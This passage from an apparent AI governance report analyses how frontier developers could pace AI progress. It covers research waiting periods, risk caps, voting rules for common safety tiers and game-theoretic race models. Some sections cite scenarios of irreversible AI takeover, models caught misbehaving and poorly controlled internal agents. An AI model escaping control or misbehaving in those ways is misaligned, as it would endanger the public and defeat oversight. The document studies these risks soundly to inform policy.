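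Fixed percentages would suit some signatories better than others. A developer with twice as many chips as its rival would keep its advantage, since it would still have twice as much computing power for research. A developer with few customers would have to leave chips idle. Publication would also help companies outside the agreement, which could use the research without slowing down. Signatories could avoid this by sharing results only among themselves, but then the public couldn't help check them.

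### A waiting period before models do AI research

The third option restricts the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project recommends either this rule or the limits on computing power, but not both. This rule would allow faster progress than those limits at first and slower progress later. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

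The date when training ends is easy to record, but it is harder to decide whether a task counts as AI research, and a company could label capability work as testing or safety work. It could also keep updating an old model and claim that the nine months had already passed. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse.

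Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that the company's chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on one model of AI progress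 and do not cover a nine-month wait, but 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate and argued for stopping instead.

If companies agreed to this rule with each other, they would need a shared definition of a new frontier model and an outside judge of the exemptions. Anthropic's version exempts safety work and lets the company itself decide what counts, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to.

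### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations in the coming period cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates. The example limit is a hazard rate of 1 percent per company per month, meaning a 1 percent chance of disaster in a given month if none has happened yet.

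The figure comes from an illustration in which a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces the risk to about 40 percent. If n companies each run a constant monthly risk r for T months, and the risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵀ.

If three companies each carry a risk of 1 percent a month, the monthly limit, for 18 months, the total risk is 42 percent. If regulation extends the transition to 36 months and every company stays at that limit, the total rises to 66 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would then require a monthly limit of about 0.47 percent. A monthly limit therefore needs an overall limit as well, because companies could comply with it throughout a long transition and still create a greater total risk.

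A risk cap can reward precautions that a speed limit misses, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving or using a safer but less efficient design. But estimating risk requires judgment, and companies will press assessors for low estimates. There is no record of past AI takeovers to correct those estimates against.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also agree on a risk level voluntarily, once they all trust the assessments. It considers such an agreement very fragile, because a single defection could send everyone back to racing. A new competitor would also cause trouble, because each company would then need a lower risk cap to keep the total the same.

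In August the group's members disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, but by December the group favoured a stricter approach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

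### A minimum interval between releases

A 2026 forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes a rule that companies could adopt without government involvement. Each developer would wait a minimum interval between its frontier releases. The interval might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would use the extra time for outside testing and publishing summaries of the risks. If one developer broke the rule, the others could shorten their intervals again.

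Anyone can check the date of a public release. Signatories would still have to agree on which releases count, because the proposal exempts minor updates and a company could split a large advance into several of them. It could also supply a model to large customers without releasing it publicly.

The first steps may delay releases very little. According to the post, frontier releases are usually four to six weeks apart, so a two-week minimum would change nothing, and the rule would begin to matter when the minimum reached about six weeks. The proposal could also mean that developers add two weeks to their usual gap, in which case it would have an immediate effect.

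Like any limit on release, the rule also does not restrict training or internal use. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer release delays as pacing, although they would give Chinese developers fewer new American models to learn from.

### What a graded duty costs, compared with a pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives a rough idea of the difference. Its restrictions were voluntary, but they came in steps, as they would under a graded duty. If an agreement had instead used the cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed as the trigger for a full pause, the pause would have begun with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The last column assumes that the later models counted as similar and that the pause was still in force at the end of November.

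| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic gave up | What a full pause would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | General sales of Mythos Preview, though selected organisations had access | All outside use of the model, its further training and work on similar models |
| **June** | Nothing more, as it ended its hold on Mythos | The general release of Mythos |
| **22 September** | Nothing more, as it released Claude Opus 5.5 | Sales of Opus 5.5 |
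| **9 November** | Nothing more, as it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Sales of both models |
| **30 November** | At least six weeks of pretraining (the first main stage of training), and 14 days' use of each new frontier model in capability research | All training and capability research on similar models, with no fixed end date |

Under the graded steps, Anthropic could keep selling models and knew roughly what each restriction would cost. A pause would have removed several products at once, for an unknown period, though a coordinated pause would also have stopped its rivals, including OpenAI's work on GPT-5.5. Anthropic acted alone, and its chief executive wrote that holding Mythos back had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Signatories to an agreement would lose less ground to one another, but they would still lose revenue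 and could fall behind developers that had not signed.

The graded steps were less burdensome partly because they let most research continue. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

Outsiders could see when the models came out, but not whether Anthropic had delayed its training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. A signatory that owed its rivals a six-week delay could still plan an early start and then postpone it. A ban on starting before a fixed date would prevent this, provided an auditor inside the company could see when training began.

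## How developers' preferences are collected and turned into common tiers

Developers that sign up to a common tier have to agree on one level of strictness, although each would choose a different one. Their choice depends on estimates of risk, such as the chance that a model will help someone carry out a major cyberattack, and on preferences, meaning how strict a rule each developer wants given the risk. Later events can show that an estimate was wrong but can't refute a preference, which nobody outside the company can observe.

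A developer may have reason to misstate its risk estimates or its preferences. A low estimate for its own model lets it avoid costly safeguards, and a high estimate for a kind of model that only a rival is building can hold the rival back. A developer that wants a fairly strict rule may ask for an extremely strict one, so that the compromise ends up closer to what it wants. Auditors can check estimates against tests, but for preferences, signatories need a rule under which developers gain nothing by lying.

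### Combining estimates of risk

The AI Futures Project proposed a cap on assessed risk, under which the government would take a weighted average of several outside assessors' risk estimates, using the same weights for every company. If the weights could differ between companies, a government could punish a company it disliked by giving more weight to the assessor who rated that company's risk highest.

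Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4, 0.8 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.4 percent, which is above the project's example limit of 1 percent, while the median (the middle figure) is 0.8 percent, which is below it. The average takes account of an assessor who may have noticed something the others missed, but it also means the company could get under the limit by persuading that assessor alone. Lowering the 3 percent estimate to 1.5 percent would bring the average down to 0.9 percent.

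Where the outcome soon becomes known, a penalty can reward honesty. Suppose an assessor believes that an event has probability p but reports q, and pays the squared difference between q and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. This works for a question such as whether a model will complete a test attack within three months. It does not work for an existential catastrophe, because an assessor who underestimated that risk would never have to pay.

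Anterola and colleagues want to replace their provisional cyber figures partly with expert estimates gathered through the IDEA protocol. Experts using this protocol give separate estimates, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates in private before the results are averaged.

### When each developer relies on its own estimate

Without an agreement, each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one party can act alone, action is taken too often, even if everyone cares only about the common good, because the most optimistic party can go ahead whatever the others think. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

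In their model, N parties each estimate the value of an initiative. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is in fact harmful, and each party has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p, the chance that any one party acts, is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one party acts is about half with four parties and 58 percent with five, even though no individual estimate is biased.

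The model fits AI best when several developers have similar AI systems and one release is enough to do the harm, as with open weights. It leaves out the money a developer earns from a release, and that money makes the problem worse in practice.

Pooling the five parties' estimates reduces the chance of a mistaken release from 58 percent to about 3 percent if they decide by majority, and to about 1.3 percent if they average honest estimates. Both figures assume independent errors. Developers that rely on the same benchmarks will tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain less from pooling.

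Parties that cannot pool their estimates can still each require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for a version in which the true value is itself random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

The curse also applies when any one party can block something good. If each of five developers has a veto and a 16 percent chance of misjudging a worthwhile agreement as harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58 percent.

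*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection concerns how often a cautious majority is right and does not affect the arithmetic. That frequency may be different for irreversible actions.

### Four rules for choosing a common level

Now suppose the developers agree on the risk and differ only in how strict they want to be. Strictness runs from 0 (no safeguards) to 10 (no release). Each developer has single-peaked preferences, meaning it has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. Five developers have ideal levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9.

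| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if the developer at 7 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| **Median** | 5 | 5 |
| **Lowest proposal binds everyone** | 2 | 2 |
| **Unanimity** | Between 2 and 4, or no agreement | Depends on the bargaining |

When the reports are averaged, the developer at 7 can move the result towards its ideal by exaggerating, and the others can do the same. If all five exaggerate as far as it helps them, the developers at 2 and 4 report 0, those at 7 and 9 report 10, and the one at 5 reports 5. The average is then 5, and no developer can do better by changing its report. That result is no worse than an honest average, but nobody can learn from the reports what most of the developers want.

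Under the lowest-proposal rule, developers have no reason to lie about their preferences. The developer that prefers 2 already gets its ideal result, and the others could only change the result by lowering it, which they don't want. The drawback is that the floor is very lenient, although signatories may exceed it.

The range for unanimity also depends on assuming that the level stays at 0 if developers fail to agree, and that each developer dislikes a level above its preferred one as much as a level equally far below it. The developer that prefers 2 would then accept any level up to 4 rather than have no agreement, but it would have good reason to claim that 2 was its limit.

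### Why no developer can gain by misreporting to the median

A rule is strategy-proof if no party can gain by misstating its preference, whatever the others report. To prove that the median is strategy-proof, take an odd number of developers, and let m be the median when one of them honestly reports its ideal level p.

- If p = m, the developer already has its ideal.
- If p is above m, any other report at or above m leaves the median where it is. A report below m either leaves it there or lowers it, which takes it further from p.
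- If p is below m, the same argument applies in reverse.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median has this property, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) then identified all the other rules with this property that ask voters only for their ideal levels, treat all voters alike, and never pick a level when another would suit some voters better and none worse. Each of these rules adds some fixed ballots, which must number fewer than the voters, and takes the median of all the ballots. Later work, such as *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) by Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, calls the fixed ballots phantom voters.

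With five developers, signatories can add up to four fixed ballots. Four ballots at 0 give a result of 2, the lowest proposal, so the lowest-proposal rule belongs to Moulin's family. Four at 10 give 9, the strictest proposal. Signatories could instead add two ballots at 10 on behalf of the public, which would raise the result from 5 to 7 without giving any developer a reason to lie.

Developers can still manipulate the median by changing the membership. If two new signatories joined, each with an ideal level of 1, the median of the seven would be 4. So the agreement would have to settle who may vote before anyone votes, and stop a company from voting twice through a subsidiary.

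### What breaks the median rule

If voters may rank the outcomes in any order, a strategy-proof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must be a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets its favourite. This result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, does not apply when preferences are single-peaked, because that restriction excludes most rankings. Of the 3,628,800 ways to rank ten levels, only 512 are single-peaked.

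AI developers may not fit the exception. A company that has fallen behind might most want a lenient rule at level 2, with a full stop at level 10 as its second choice because that would let it catch up. It might like a moderate rule at level 5 least, because that would cost it money and leave the leaders ahead. If two other developers report 5 and 10 and the company honestly reports 2, the median is 5, its worst outcome. If it reports 10 instead, the median is 10, which it prefers to 5.

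Agreements also cover several kinds of risk, and developers can trade one against another. Suppose developer A wants a cyber level of 8 and a biology level of 3, B wants 3 and 8, and C wants 3 for both. If all three report honestly, the median is 3 for each risk. If A and B both report 8 for both risks, both medians rise to 8. A and B each gain if they care more about their own priority than about the other risk, and C loses on both. A single developer cannot gain by misreporting, provided that its wishes about one risk do not depend on the level set for the other. A company with a fixed safety budget would not meet that condition, because a stricter cyber rule would leave it less to spend on biology. Moulin expected that extending his results to two dimensions would be difficult.

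Side payments can distort the median even on a single scale. The developer at 9 could offer the one at 5 cheap computing power in return for a report of 7. The reports would then be 2, 4, 7, 7 and 9, and the median would rise from 5 to 7.

The right to leave has a similar effect, even if the agreement would survive a departure. If the developer that prefers level 2 would quit rather than accept anything above 4, the developer that prefers 9 might report 3. That would lower the median to 4 and keep all five developers in the agreement, which the developer that prefers 9 may value more than one extra step of strictness. The proof assumes that a report affects only the level, but here it also affects who stays.

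### What it would take to pay for honesty

Payments can induce developers to report honestly across a much wider range of preferences. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) names the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism as one of the famous general solutions for parties with private information. Each party states the monetary value it places on each outcome. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total, and each party pays for the loss its participation causes the others.

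Suppose three developers must choose between a lenient and a strict floor. Relative to the lenient floor, the strict one is worth $50 million to A and $20 million to B, and it costs C $60 million. The net gain is $10 million, so the strict floor wins. Without A, the lenient floor would have won and left B and C $40 million better off in total, so A pays $40 million. By the same reasoning, B pays $10 million. C pays nothing because its participation did not change the result.

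A cannot lower its payment by lying, because the payment depends only on what B and C state. If A claimed the rule was worth less than $40 million to it, it would lose a rule that it actually values at $50 million.

Under this scheme, though, C loses $60 million and would rather leave. A and B cannot pay C directly, because C would then gain by overstating its loss, so an outsider has to keep their $50 million. The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If A and B each claimed $100 million, neither claim alone would change the result, so both would get the strict floor without paying. The total would leave out harm to the public unless somebody entered a figure on the public's behalf.

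### A vote on one carbon price

Climate negotiators face a similar problem, which economists have studied in more detail. Weitzman (2015), in *Voting on Prices vs. Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, imagines an assembly that sets a single global minimum carbon price by majority vote, with votes weighted by population. Each country keeps the revenue it collects.

Let m be the number of people and bᵢ the benefit to person i of one tonne less of emissions. In Weitzman's model, a small rise in the price makes everyone cut emissions by the same amount, k. Person i gains m × k × bᵢ from all the cuts together. At a price P, the person's own cut costs P × k. The two are equal at the person's ideal price,

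Pᵢ = m × bᵢ.

The preferences are single-peaked, so the vote produces a price of m times the median benefit, while the best price for the world is m times the average benefit. If three people value a tonne at $1, $2 and $6, they vote for a price of $6 (three times the median), although $9 (three times the average) would be best. Weitzman sees no clear reason why the median should lie above or below the average in practice. His later paper, *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, argues that the voted price is unlikely to differ sharply from the social cost of carbon.

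The vote comes close because a higher price costs each voter something but also binds everyone else. Negotiations over separate national quotas lack this balance, since each country wants a large quota and gains nothing by asking for less. Weitzman also thinks the near-unanimity that United Nations climate talks require makes significant progress virtually impossible. His assembly is a thought experiment, and he describes its main assumption, that countries would accept the vote, as heroic.

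### An experiment with common commitments

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested a related idea with 500 participants at a laboratory in Munich. Groups of four could invest money in a shared project. Each unit invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to every member, so a member who invested alone lost money, but all four did better if everyone invested. Members differed in their starting funds and returns.

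Each member first chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined then had three minutes to exchange proposals, under one of three designs:

- **Individual commitments:** each member promised its own investment, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement.
- **Complex common commitment:** members had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate amount for each of them, as the Kyoto negotiators attempted.
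- **Uniform common commitment:** each member proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding.

The percentages for commitments and investments in the table are relative to the level that was best for the group, and they include people who did not join the negotiation.

| | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joined the negotiation (enforced)** | 83% | 88% | 82% |
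| **Average commitment (enforced)** | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| **Average investment (enforced)** | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Average investment (not enforced)** | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The rule that adopts the lowest proposal did well, though it might be expected to produce very little. When all four members took part, they agreed on 96 percent of the best level. The member with the lowest proposal could raise everyone's investment by raising its own proposal. If a member's return is 0.4, one extra unit from all four members brings it 1.6 units for the 1 it invests. With only two members in the negotiation, it would get back 0.8, a loss.

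Only 43 percent of complex negotiations ended in agreement. When they succeeded, the members committed to 87 percent of the best level. In a further experiment, where all four members had the same funds and returns, investment was about equal under the complex design (58 percent) and the uniform design (57 percent). Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that when members differ, the uniform rule helps mainly by giving them an obvious point to agree on.

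Enforcement also raised investment most under the uniform design, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual commitments and 14 for complex ones.

### What carries over to AI developers

Developers' current safety policies resemble individual commitments, and the experiment suggests that a single common minimum would achieve more. A common minimum has the same advantage in AI as in the experiment, because a developer that proposes a stricter one also binds its rivals. The results are also evidence against negotiating a separate bargain for each developer.

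The comparison is weaker because developers' preferences may be further apart. The four members in Schmidt and Ockenfels's study differed in wealth but wanted nearly the same thing. Two benefited from further investment up to a total of 340 units, and the other two up to 300. If developers' ideal levels were 2 and 9, the gap would be much larger, and the lowest proposal would produce a weak rule even if everyone behaved as the theory predicts. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this danger for 192 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club of major ones.

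Members of the laboratory groups also gained nothing from doing better than one another. AI developers compete for rank, so one of them may reject a floor that burdens it more than its rivals, even if the floor makes everyone safer.

Weitzman's result applies less well to developers, because his voters include everyone who suffers from emissions, while developers bear only a small part of the harm that their models could cause. If that part were 1 percent and developers voted only on their own losses, his model would set protection based on about 1 percent of the harm, even if they all voted honestly.

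A carbon price is also one number, whereas a safety tier combines a threshold, a test and a list of safeguards. Signatories could reduce these to one scale by ranking complete packages by strictness and voting on them, but they would still have to agree on the ranking.

Uncertainty about the danger is another obstacle. In the climate experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups coordinated well when they knew exactly where catastrophe began. When they did not know, coordination collapsed, although they still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold. AI developers do not know exactly where the danger begins, so a sharp threshold in an agreement may help them coordinate even if the danger itself has no exact starting point.

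### Mechanisms proposed for AI so far

Nobody appears to have proposed or tried a mechanism for collecting AI developers' own preferences about strictness. Recent work on AI and voting is about the preferences of the public or of the people a system affects.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should permit when people report both how they rank the options and which ones they find acceptable. One of their rules protects minorities. A group with a share s of the voters can block an option if none of its members finds that option acceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it.

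This rule would narrow the five developers' choice without settling it. Suppose the levels are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and each developer prefers levels closer to its ideal. Two developers make up 40 percent of the voters, so they can block an unacceptable level if both prefer more than 60 percent of the levels to it. The developers with ideals of 2 and 4 could together block 8, 9 and 10, and those with ideals of 7 and 9 could block 1, 2 and 3, which would leave levels 4 to 7. A developer might still gain by claiming that an acceptable level is unacceptable.

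*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a way for people to start or halt AI agents by putting resources behind their choice. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Four people who contribute 1 unit each count for 16, while one person who contributes 4 units counts for 4. Starting an agent requires a larger margin of support than keeping it running. The scheme's designer cannot raise the safety ceiling, which depends on evaluations and fixed red lines.

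Developers could separate evidence from preferences in the same way, by letting tests set a minimum level and voting only on whether to go above it. If the tests set the minimum at 6, the level would be 6 even though the five developers' median preference is 5, and no developer could gain by misreporting its preference. For example, the developer that prefers 5 could raise the level to 7 by reporting 10, but 7 is further than 6 from what it wants.

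## Why a signatory would break the agreement: models of a single decision

Once signatories agree on how strict to be, each must decide whether to comply. A breach can win a developer customers and a technical lead, but it can also contribute to a disaster that hurts the developer itself.

Suppose two developers get 5 units each if both comply. If one defects, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both defect, neither has an advantage, so each gets 5. Any breach also raises the chance of a disaster that would harm both, so whenever at least one defects, each loses a further X. X is the added chance of a disaster multiplied by the developer's loss if it happens. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

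| | Any X | X = 2 | X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both comply** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **It defects alone** | 8 − X | 6 | 4 |
| **Its rival defects alone** | 2 − X | 0 | −2 |
| **Both defect** | 5 − X | 3 | 1 |

With X = 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by defecting whether its rival complies (6 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 0). With X = 4, the game is a stag hunt. A developer that trusts its rival to comply will also comply, because complying brings 5 and defecting brings 4. One that expects a breach will still defect, because 1 is better than −2.

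Defecting always gains a developer 3 units of market position. It costs X only if the rival complies, because otherwise the rival's breach has already created the danger. If p is the probability that the rival complies, complying pays when

pX > 3.

When X = 4, keeping the agreement is worthwhile for a developer only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will keep it too, and when X = 2, keeping it is not worthwhile even if the developer is certain that its rival will.

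A penalty of f for defecting changes the condition to pX + f > 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty above 3 makes compliance the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 1.5 works only if the developer is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will comply. In the stag hunt, reassurance alone can be enough, but a penalty of 1 would lower the confidence each developer needs in the other's compliance from 75 to 50 percent.

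The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks X is 2 and the other thinks it is 4, the first will defect. If the second knows this, it will defect too. Reassuring the second developer won't help, because it is right to fear that the first will defect. The agreement needs a penalty that deters the first.

### Whose loss counts

X in these calculations is the developer's own expected loss. If a breach adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which the developer would lose 200 units and everyone else 20,000, X is 2, while the expected loss to society as a whole is 202. The developer defects to gain a single unit despite that larger loss.

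An essay in Time about talk of an AI arms race similarly argues that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their investment, however large the disaster. But executives who fear for their own lives may put X much higher than the accounts would suggest.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would permanently lose their profits in a disaster. The threat of that loss gives both firms a reason for restraint, but the model leaves out harm to anyone else. Making developers pay for such harm would raise X, so liability can help an agreement hold even if the agreement has no penalties.

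### RAND's model of two countries

The table is a special case of the model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. The players are countries, each assumed to be able to direct its companies. They race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. Each country proceeds at either a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one develops AGI first.

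The first country receives A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game has the structure of a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). With A = 9, B = 1 and x = 1/8, the gain is 3 and the payoffs match those in the table, with c in place of X.

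Despite the report's title, the model allows for either game. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c, so they cannot tell which game the United States and China are playing. They also note that a second mover might have the advantage, which would weaken or remove the reason to hurry.

The stag hunt depends on another of their assumptions, that one country's acceleration brings the full danger and a second country's adds nothing. They acknowledge that changing this would change the game. If each breach instead added its own risk, both developers would lose X after one breach and 2X after two. A developer facing a defector would get 2 − X by complying and 5 − 2X by defecting, so complying would be better if X were above 3. The same condition applies when the rival complies. The game is then no longer a stag hunt, and with X = 4 a developer should comply even if it is certain that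 its rival will not.

The right assumption depends on the type of breach. Once one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a rival that holds back a similar one prevents little further harm. But if several developers run poorly controlled AI agents internally, each adds a separate chance of an accident, so restraint by one still helps. Rules on internal use may therefore depend less than rules on open weights on developers trusting each other to comply, provided they consider the danger to themselves large enough.

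### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Journalists and commentators often assume that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if they all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of a stag hunt. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still race even if it were certain that the others would slow down.

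The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it might not. Let W be the value of building superintelligence first and keeping control of it, D the loss if the builder loses control, and q the probability of losing control. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Building it while a rival abstains is worth

(1 − q)W − qD,

which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50 percent before a player prefers to abstain. If it is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. How much a player dreads a rival's victory makes no difference to this threshold, because a rival that abstains cannot win.

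The more a player dreads its rival's victory, the surer it must be that the rival will abstain before it abstains itself. Suppose that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that a rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If the risk of losing control is 11 percent, the game is already a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but a player should abstain only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival will. If the risk is 20 percent, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. If the risk stays at 20 percent but a rival's victory is five times as bad as one's own is good, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Two players can therefore be in a stag hunt and still be very likely to race.

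The argument also assumes that abstaining removes all the danger. An agreement on safety tiers lets development continue, so some risk remains even if everyone complies. A chief executive might put the total risk from AI at 20 percent but believe that breaking the agreement adds only one percentage point. Complying would then be the better choice only if the disaster were more than a hundred times as bad as the breach is profitable. So a developer's public statements about the risk of AI don't show that it would comply.

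### Choosing how much safety to give up

A signatory can also break an agreement partly, for instance by shortening a test. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Their 2016 article made the model a standard starting point for later work on AI races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms as the players.

In the model, n teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, from 0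 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster).

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

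s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. If the teams had agreed on full safety, a small secret cut would pay whenever en is greater than μ. More teams make each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own project dangerous. More enmity makes winning matter more. A larger μ means that skill counts for more in the race and cutting safety counts for less.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they need it most to win. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and with a lead of Δ over the second team it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it.

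The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and on μ. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42 percent with public information and 33 percent with private information.

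Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model produces very high risks because it treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If a disaster is worth −D instead of 0, the safety level with no information becomes μ(1 + D)/(en). Five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 would then choose full safety once D reached 4, whereas the original model gives them an 80 percent chance of disaster. The directions of the effects are more useful than the percentages, and they suggest that an agreement is harder to keep when there are more signatories and they are more hostile to each other. Armstrong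 and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption in a model of two states. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

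e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m = 1, and 88 percent when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

When luck matters more, cutting safety gives less of an advantage, so the race is generally safer. Public information also does less harm. Close rivals still learn from it that they are close and are tempted to cut safety, but distant rivals learn that they have little to gain by competing. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6.

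Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and American intelligence overestimated it. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows a state speeding up because it wrongly thought it was behind. It is weaker evidence that states cut safety, the behavior the model describes.

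The risk also rises if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state then gains less from being careful, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. This assumption fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner is dangerous, since an unreleased prototype can also do harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

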